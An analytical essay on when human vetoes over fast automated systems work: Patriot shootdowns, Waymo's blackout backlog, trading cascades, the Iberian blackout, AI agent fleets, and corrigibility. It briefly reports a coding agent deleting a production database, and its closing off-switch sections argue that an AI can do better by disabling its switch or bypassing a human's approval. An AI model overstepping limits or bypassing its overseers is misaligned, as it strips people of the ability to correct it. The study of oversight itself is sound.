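The share of unforeseen situations that edge components recognise is harder to measure, because their logs mark only the ones they detected. Independent reviewers would have to search ordinary recordings for the rest. If one such situation occurs per 1,000 hours on average, they would need about 300,000 hours of recordings to find 300.

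Staged tests are quicker. If a system recognised all of 299 independent test situations as unforeseen, its operators could be 95% confident that it would recognise at least 99% of situations like them. They would also need to know its false-alarm rate, since a car could score perfectly by treating everything as unforeseen. Giving remote operators the same situations, with the data and delays they would have in practice, would show whether live judgement does better.

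A staged situation is never entirely unforeseen, because somebody has to think of it. Test writers can reduce this problem by working separately from the people who set the limits and by drawing on accidents at other companies. For example, a tester who had never heard of the Cruise accident might not have thought to put a person under the car with only her leg in view.

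## Whether people at the top can notice a fault and act in time

When preset limits fail, a person with a veto is supposed to catch the mistake. Armies and companies have given people vetoes over fast machines for decades, so there is a record of how well people use them. Two of the best-documented cases are an American air defence system in 2003 and a fleet of robotaxis in 2025.

### Patriot in 2003

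During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human side of these accidents. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

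When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where fewer objects could be mistaken for a target. The Army began using automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement.

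On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft, got no reply and launched.

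Several things had gone wrong before that moment. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Programmers had based the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

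The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited for that if they had a minute, but would have had little chance to in 10 seconds. Either way, the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

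After this accident, commanders tried to add a human check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, its interceptor found the F-18.

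An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew what they had fired at. The director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, so the new check failed because its operator misunderstood what it did.

### Rare enemies and trusting crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the number of friendly aircraft with the number of enemy missiles. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. American batteries carried out 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) shot down friendly aircraft, although this was only about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. When enemy missiles are this rare compared with friendly aircraft, an alarm is much less reliable than the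 system's overall accuracy suggests.

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training. Training consisted largely of drills that rewarded crews for carrying out routines quickly and correctly. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the crew has formal authority over it.

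The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown, when it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the veto to people with a wider view of the airspace, but there is often too little time to get their permission to fire at a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

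The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common in a later operational test of upgraded software. The test shows that new software and procedures weren't enough by themselves. The test crews' training had fallen short of its goals, though, so the test can't show how well an expert crew would do.

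Hawley thinks defending against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, and he doesn't conclude that people should approve every shot. He also thinks operators who distrust the machine too much can be as dangerous as those who trust it too much.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" and the resulting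 backlog held up some cars and added to congestion.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

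The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The city concedes that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

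The connection to remote staff is fast, with a one-way delay that is normally 150 to 250 milliseconds, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. Waymo told a city hearing in March that the system had been overwhelmed, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*.

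The queue model shows how this could happen. Suppose that 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 829 cars keep sending requests, each car gets an answer about once every 5.9 minutes. If a car normally drives for two minutes between requests, it waits for the other 3.9 minutes, and about two-thirds of the cars are stopped at any moment.

| Arrangement | Average time to an answer |
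|---|---|
| 70 agents, a request after every 2 minutes of driving | 3.9 minutes |
| 140 agents, a request after every 2 minutes of driving | 1 minute |
| 70 agents, a request after every 10 minutes of driving | about 30 seconds |

(The 30 seconds and the driving times are invented. In reality, the 829 cars weren't all in the area at once, and the agents also had to serve other cities.)

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests, which, on these numbers, works better than doubling the staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests, so managers can respond sooner.

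But the change removes human checks during a blackout, when junctions are most confusing. Whether this makes the cars more dangerous depends on how often staff correctly told a car to wait. If they nearly always told it to go, the checks caused delay and prevented little harm.

People outside the companies also want more human backup. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules on how quickly and competently remote drivers must respond. San Francisco wants companies to prepare emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans with city agencies.

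CBS News reports that cars also lost contact altogether when mobile service failed, and more staff would not have helped them. A prompt answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Senator Markey's office says that every robotaxi company it questioned had claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that this incident casts doubt on the claim.

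### Targets in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces have a similar shortage of reviewers but many more decisions to review. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, an AI system that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to attack.

At that rate, a new target appears every 50 seconds, day and night. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, Ukraine would need six analysts on duty at all times, which is a small team for an army. At 20 seconds each, the time the Israeli officer reported spending on Lavender's targets, two people working full-time could approve them all. Judging whether the review is real therefore also requires knowing how many analysts there are, how long they spend on each target and how many wrong targets they reject.

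The essay raises the question of when validation becomes a fiction, but it has no measurements of this. It shows why reviewers are scarce. Front-line units operate at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week.

Jamming prevents operators from calling off an attack near its end, however many operators there are. Carey's account of the war describes links failing hundreds of metres before impact. If the link fails at 300 metres, a drone flying at 20 metres a second takes another 15 seconds to reach its target, and an operator who notices a civilian in that time can't stop the attack.

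Ukraine has partly given up on having people approve each air-defence interception. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without that approval. The essay defends this by arguing that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. The argument is strong as long as Octopus hits only drones, because a mistaken interception would then destroy a machine rather than kill aircrew, as Patriot's mistakes did.

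### Permission requests and a deleted database

Many software developers also stop checking, even though they work in much quieter conditions than a missile crew. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests, but this doesn't prove they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers caught a planted dangerous command. This is much better evidence. With more than 1,000 testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The testers also had time to read the command, because it needed their approval to run.

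In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database in seconds. Someone watching the agent's output would have had only those seconds to notice the command, understand it and stop it. An approval request before the deletion would have removed the time pressure, but the experiment suggests that many people would have clicked "yes". Designers can avoid relying on human approval by not giving the agent permission to delete the database.

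### What laboratory studies add

Psychologists have studied this kind of inattention since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a dial and report its occasional double steps. They missed more as the session went on. The task was easy and they had nothing else to do, so boredom alone can make people miss a signal. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from this line of research.

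After the Patriot accidents, General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the same problem as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

In driving studies, drivers took about three seconds on average to respond to an alarm and about seven to regain control. These are best cases for oversight, because the drivers were alerted that they had to act. The Patriot crew had no signal that their alarm was false, and Anthropic's testers had no warning of which command was dangerous. The driving figures are therefore best treated as minimum times for faults that people have to discover themselves.

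### Why each veto failed

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks oversight into steps that can fail separately. To monitor a system, people need the relevant information, and must detect the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the capability to act, including authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible, including in the time available.

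| What people lacked | Steps in the framework | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the fault | Information, detection | The Patriot crew without its communications equipment; probably most of Anthropic's testers |
| Understanding | Interpretation | The director who ordered launchers to ready; perhaps the agent who misjudged the school bus |
| Authority | Capability | Emergency dispatchers who needed Waymo to move its cars |
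| Time | Feasibility | Waymo's backlog; the deleted database; a drone after jamming cuts its link |

Several cases belong in more than one row. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information and, if Hawley's figure is right, time. They had the authority to hold fire, but their training had made them unwilling to use it. Gaube and colleagues count willingness as part of capability, which is useful because an organisation can formally grant people a veto and then train them never to use it.

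Slowing the machine down helps only when the problem is a lack of time. Another minute would not have helped the tactical director unless someone had used it to point out that the batteries were in automatic mode. It might have helped the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, because the aircraft was about to change course. Supporters of restriction are right that people need time, but a rule that guarantees it would still allow many of these failures.

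Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people watch for patterns and change the system. Waymo's managers exercised systemic oversight when they suspended the service and later changed how often the cars ask for help. The suspension was useful, but it came almost an hour after requests surged, and cars kept blocking streets into the evening. As the sceptics allow, people in charge of a fleet can stop it even when they can't review each action, but somebody has to notice the pattern first, and some cars may already be stuck when the order reaches them.

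### A trial that could settle the question

Accidents are a biased sample of how human oversight performs, because a successful veto leaves little trace. For example, nobody opens an inquiry when a Patriot crew correctly holds its fire. A fair test would plant known faults in the reviewers' ordinary work and measure how much harm the reviewers prevented.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a trial should use the same measure. Suppose one team detects 90 of 100 planted faults, but always after the damage is permanent, while another detects 40 and stops all of them in time. The second team should score higher because it is the only one that prevented harm. The score should also subtract the harm reviewers cause by blocking good actions or making machines wait, for example by delaying an ambulance.

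Planted faults have to be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes will watch more carefully than they normally do. Some airport X-ray machines already insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. Remote staff for robotaxis could similarly receive recorded scenes among their live requests, with no real car depending on the answer.

Estimating a catch rate to within five percentage points takes at most about 385 planted faults. A company like Waymo, with 70 agents on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts, has 210 shifts a day, so planting one fault per shift would provide enough cases in two days. A trial on ordinary days would not measure the catch rate during a blackout, so the company would need to repeat it with a simulated surge in which requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

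Missile crews would need exercises instead. The Defense Science Board has already asked for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises", and the same scenarios could serve as tests. Half the crews could get 10 seconds to decide, and the others 60 seconds. If the crews with more time prevented much more harm, that would support slowing the weapon wherever the threat allows. If they did no better, training and displays would be a more useful way to spend the money.

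The trial should also run the same faults with no reviewer and with an automatic supervisor. A human veto is worth keeping if it prevents more harm than it causes, even after an automatic supervisor has caught the easy faults. The answer may well differ between a developer approving a deletion and a crew facing twelve missiles, so each system would need its own trial.

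## Whether fast local actions combine into failures of the whole system

The whole system can fail even if every edge component stays within its limits and every reviewer catches the faults on their own screen, because components react to each other. Their reactions can form a feedback loop, in which a change in one component comes back to it larger. Such a loop can run much faster than anyone in the strategic layer can follow. This matters for advance control and automatic supervision, because most of the limits their supporters propose apply to one machine at a time.

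### Loops that no single limit covers

Suppose two programs, A and B, each respond to a change in the other's output by changing their own output 1.2 times as much. Both obey a rule that limits each response to 1.25 times the change received. A disturbance of one unit goes round the loop and comes back as 1.44 units. If each round takes a tenth of a second, the disturbance is 38 times its original size after one second and about 56,000 times after three seconds, roughly the time an average driver takes to retake control of a car.

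If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two programs' responses to one unit of change, a disturbance dies out only if

$$g_A \, g_B < 1$$

A's response of 1.2 is safe when its partner's response is 0.8 but dangerous when its partner's is 0.9. An inspector who examines A alone therefore can't tell whether it is safe.

A stricter rule, that every program's response must be smaller than the change it responds to, would make any pair safe but not necessarily a larger group. If every machine in a fleet responds to a change in any other machine by only 2% of that change, a disturbance in a fleet of 41 shrinks by a fifth each round, because the responses to the 40 other machines add up to 80%. In a fleet of 61 they add up to 120%, so the disturbance grows by a fifth each round. The operator could make a stable fleet unstable just by buying more machines of an approved type.

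In 2011, the pricing software of two Amazon booksellers accidentally formed a feedback loop. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one seller's software priced a textbook on flies at 1.27 times its rival's price, while the rival's software set its own price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each rule is reasonable for a shop with one competitor that prices sensibly, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day, until it passed $23 million. The loop was slow enough for a person to stop, but neither seller was monitoring the prices.

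Stamouli and colleagues' guarantee for a planner and its robot assumes that nothing disturbs the robot, so it doesn't cover cases where a second robot disturbs the first by reacting to it.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In their joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC) describe two separate crises. One was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the other was in individual shares.

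| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | Fast traders that had bought some of the contracts start selling them |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
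| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to climb |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. This would keep its sales a small share of the market, but volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. The fast traders were reselling the same contracts to each other, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell more. Under a 9% rule, sales grow from one minute to the next whenever each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading.

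The fast traders also kept to their limits. *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading data, counts only 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 traders that day. They kept their holdings small, as they usually did, and the study concludes that they did not cause the crash. Limiting holdings is sensible for one trader, but it meant the market's fastest buyers could not keep what they bought.

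In the last second before the pause, a faster loop of automatic selling pushed the price down. Many investors protect themselves with stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. CME Group's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that a stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 points pushed the price down to 1,058.25. That triggered another stop order for 150 contracts at 1,059, which pushed the price to 1,056.

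CME, which runs the exchange, had software to detect this chain. If triggered stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, the exchange's computers stopped matching trades for five seconds, while traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The pause interrupted the chain and gave buyers time to place orders. This did not require anyone to diagnose the fault, which would have been impossible in five seconds.

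Duffy had an interest in crediting the exchange's software, and his account says that buyers from several firms had begun to absorb the selling just before the pause, so the price might have recovered anyway. Individual shares offer a rough comparison. They had no such pause, and many kept falling for minutes after the E-mini began to recover, but many also had far fewer buyers to begin with. More than 20,000 trades in shares and funds took place at prices over 60% away from their values moments before.

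Two other safeguards worked less well. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, which Duffy believes made some of the falls worse. A market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because at that time of day it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell by just under 10%.

### A limit that nothing enforced

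In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block orders over preset limits before they reach the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a broker that lacked these controls.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, a technician installing new software on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still held old code that could no longer stop once an order was complete. When the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending small orders for the same customers. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

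Knight's failure came more from a missing feedback loop than from a runaway one. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The error showed only in the total, because each small order looked normal on its own.

The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic check on the total could have stopped the router almost at once. The account also held positions from other sources, which made it harder for people to work out what was happening.

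Knight's staff had far more time than a missile crew would, and they still made things worse. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff noticed the growing positions on a screen that lagged and did not show the limits. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which gave those servers the same fault. The sceptics could cite this as a harmful human correction, although a cruder one, disconnecting the faulty system from the market, would have worked without a diagnosis. Knight had no procedure for doing that.

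The 2010 rule was in force when this happened. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Price bands since 2010

Since 2013, American exchanges have applied price bands to individual shares. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the first trigger for a market-wide halt from a 10% fall to a 7% fall. CME still uses short pauses, which typically last two to ten seconds, according to Topstep, a firm that funds traders.

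The bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when exchanges paused trading more than 1,200 times. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they couldn't do this reliably while some of the shares weren't trading, so a pause in one security made another harder to price. According to NexusFi, a website for traders, E-mini futures also hit their bands several times before the stock market opened, and some stop orders executed about 40 points below the level their owners expected.

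The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but prices kept falling until later that month. A pause can only remove the part of a fall that comes from traders reacting to each other, and investors also had real bad news to absorb, so the continued fall was not a failure of the breaker. The record since 2010 supports pauses as a way to interrupt a cascade, but gives less support to setting them for each share separately.

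### How a grid divides its work

A power grid can't pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment. Engineers instead give each layer of control its own time scale. In continental Europe, these are roughly as follows:

| What happens | How fast | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Relays disconnect equipment that is in danger, or cut off customers to save the grid | Fractions of a second | Local devices |
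| Generators adjust their voltage | Seconds | Local controllers |
| Generators and batteries respond to a change in frequency | Up to 30 seconds | Local controllers |
| Reserves bring the frequency back to normal | About five minutes | Central software |
| Operators call up more reserves, switch equipment and change exports | Minutes or longer | People |

Frequency falls when there is too little generation. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that builds electric and magnetic fields and delivers no energy to customers. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it.

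### Ninety seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout caused by excessively high voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives a fuller account of the sequence of events.

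| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes in which power swings back and forth; operators damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly as large solar and wind plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
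| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces start to disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The blackout was complete five seconds later, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

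A generator disconnects to protect itself when the voltage gets too high. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects. Many solar and wind plants made this worse even while they were connected. They absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as Spanish rules allowed, so when they reduced output they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

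Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules, so they were wrong even locally. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had also blamed plants that disconnected wrongly or failed to control voltage, though it had its own conduct to defend. Better compliance might therefore have slowed or prevented the cascade.

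However, the rules left almost no margin. They let the grid run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A plant and the grid operator could both follow their rules, and the plant could still disconnect at the top of the permitted range. The grid had also passed its standard security check that morning, but that check tests whether the grid could survive the loss of any single element and gives little information about losses that cause further losses.

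Operators had minutes to damp the power swings and succeeded, but doing so raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Someone had to connect the rest by hand, and only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism with Europe. pv magazine reports that operators also had no live measure of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

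The automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. They cut off customers when the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. This is a serious problem for the case for automatic supervision, because the supervisor was fast enough but was designed to prevent a different failure.

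One automatic action probably helped. Relays disconnected the lines to France once Spain had fallen out of step. This cut Spain off from help but stopped the collapse from spreading across the border, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the European system.

Better measurement could have given people an earlier warning. EPRI, an electricity research institute, says the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before the blackout of 28 April 2025, and that frequent disconnections were a symptom of a system-wide problem. Europe's scale for classifying incidents would have missed even the final surge. gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the investigators' report, shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for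 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

The investigators recommend switching the reactors automatically, using generators that respond to voltage, and adding sensors that take synchronised measurements across the grid. Their simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The strategic layer would then be useful for deciding, days or years ahead, how much of that capacity to keep ready.

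### Fleets of AI agents

AI agents that share a model may react to the same event in the same way at the same time, as the solar plants did. AI agents also tend to react more slowly than relays. If two agents each take five seconds to respond to the other, and each response is 1.2 times the last, as with programs A and B, a disturbance grows about ninefold in a minute. A person could still catch it, but only by watching the right total.

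Recent experiments don't settle how often fast local actions combine into failures of the whole system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have its Claude model run a small office shop. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved a lot after the company added newer models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The second agent was therefore not a reliable safeguard, but the losses came largely from people who talked the system into bad deals. Anthropic also changed several things at once, so the results can't show whether the two agents amplified or corrected each other's mistakes.

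Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules written for single models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only when agents are deployed. For example, if 1,000 purchasing agents may each spend €50,000 a week, one false report of a shortage could lead them to spend a total of €50 million. A cap on their combined spending would prevent that, but each agent would have to check a shared total before buying, which takes time and a working connection. A company could instead give each agent a small fixed share of the cap. This would work without a connection, but agents with urgent needs would run out while others had money left.

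A better experiment would plant one small mistake in a simulated company run by agents, such as the false report of a shortage, and count the mistaken actions that follow. Researchers could use Canale and Soulis's method of repeated runs from the same starting point, here with and without the mistake. Let $R$ be the average number of further mistakes that each mistaken action directly causes. If $R$ is below one, a single mistake leads on average to a total of

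$$\frac{1}{1 - R}$$

mistakes, counting the original. That is two if $R$ is 0.5 and ten if $R$ is 0.9. If $R$ is above one, mistakes can multiply until something outside the loop stops them. Telling 0.9 apart from one would take about 350 traced mistakes, assuming that each causes others independently.

The researchers should vary the fleet's size and load, because $R$ can rise with both. A fleet of ten agents might pass easily on a quiet day, as the Spanish grid did on the morning of the blackout. Some fleets should have only limits on individual agents, while others should also have a cap on the total and an automatic pause. If $R$ stayed well below one in large, busy fleets with individual limits alone, supporters of advance control could reasonably set limits agent by agent. If it didn't, and the caps and pauses stopped the spread, people would have to set limits for the whole fleet and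 leave machines to enforce them. The researchers should also record how long the number of mistakes takes to double. A person watching the total could stop mistakes that double every hour, but only an automatic pause could stop mistakes that double every second.

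## Whether edge components accept correction when links and information are poor

An order to pause a fleet works only if each component receives it and stops. A jammed drone may never receive the order, and a software agent may lose track of it in a long conversation. AI safety researchers also worry that a machine will receive the order and carry on because stopping would prevent it from reaching its goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist.

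### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot can take one action but can only estimate how much that action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to get the best result for her, not to preserve itself.

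Suppose the robot estimates that the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows the true value, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 2 on average. The robot does better with a working off switch because her decision is based on information it lacks.

More generally, let $U$ be the action's value and $\pi(U)$ the probability that she lets it go ahead. The advantage of waiting is

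$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\ 0)$$

Waiting for the human never leaves the robot worse off if she always chooses correctly, but it can if she makes mistakes. In the example, if she chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $2 - 3e$, so the robot does better by acting at once when she is wrong more than a third of the time.

The advantage also disappears when the robot has no doubt. If it is certain that the action is worth 4, waiting can't improve the result and loses value whenever she wrongly refuses. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error.

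Poor links weaken the case for waiting in the same way. An edge component with good sensors has less doubt about its surroundings, while a supervisor with outdated information makes more mistakes. If the supervisor's orders had no connection with what was happening, the component would learn nothing useful from them.

Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it waits more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn the action's value only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Most edge components have such a source in their own sensors.

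### When each side has different information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases where neither the human nor the AI has all the information. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

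| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, approving would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it would be worth +2, so she approves. Averaged over all four combinations, the result is

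$$\frac{0 + 0 - 1 + 5}{4} = 1$$

The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to

$$\frac{3 + 0 - 1 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}$$

The human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goal, yet both do best if it bypasses her half the time.

So far, waiting for her answer has carried no penalty. Suppose instead that each wait loses $c$ points, for example because the work is urgent. With modern code, waiting is then worth $2.5 - c$ on average, while running the code without asking and not running it are both worth zero. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if $c$ is below 2.5. If each minute of waiting lost half a point, the limit would be five minutes, which was the average wait for one reviewer with forty-eight machines.

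When the loss from waiting exceeds that amount, or the link is dead, doing nothing has no higher average payoff for the assistant than a gamble that crashes the computer half the time, so someone has to choose a default beforehand.

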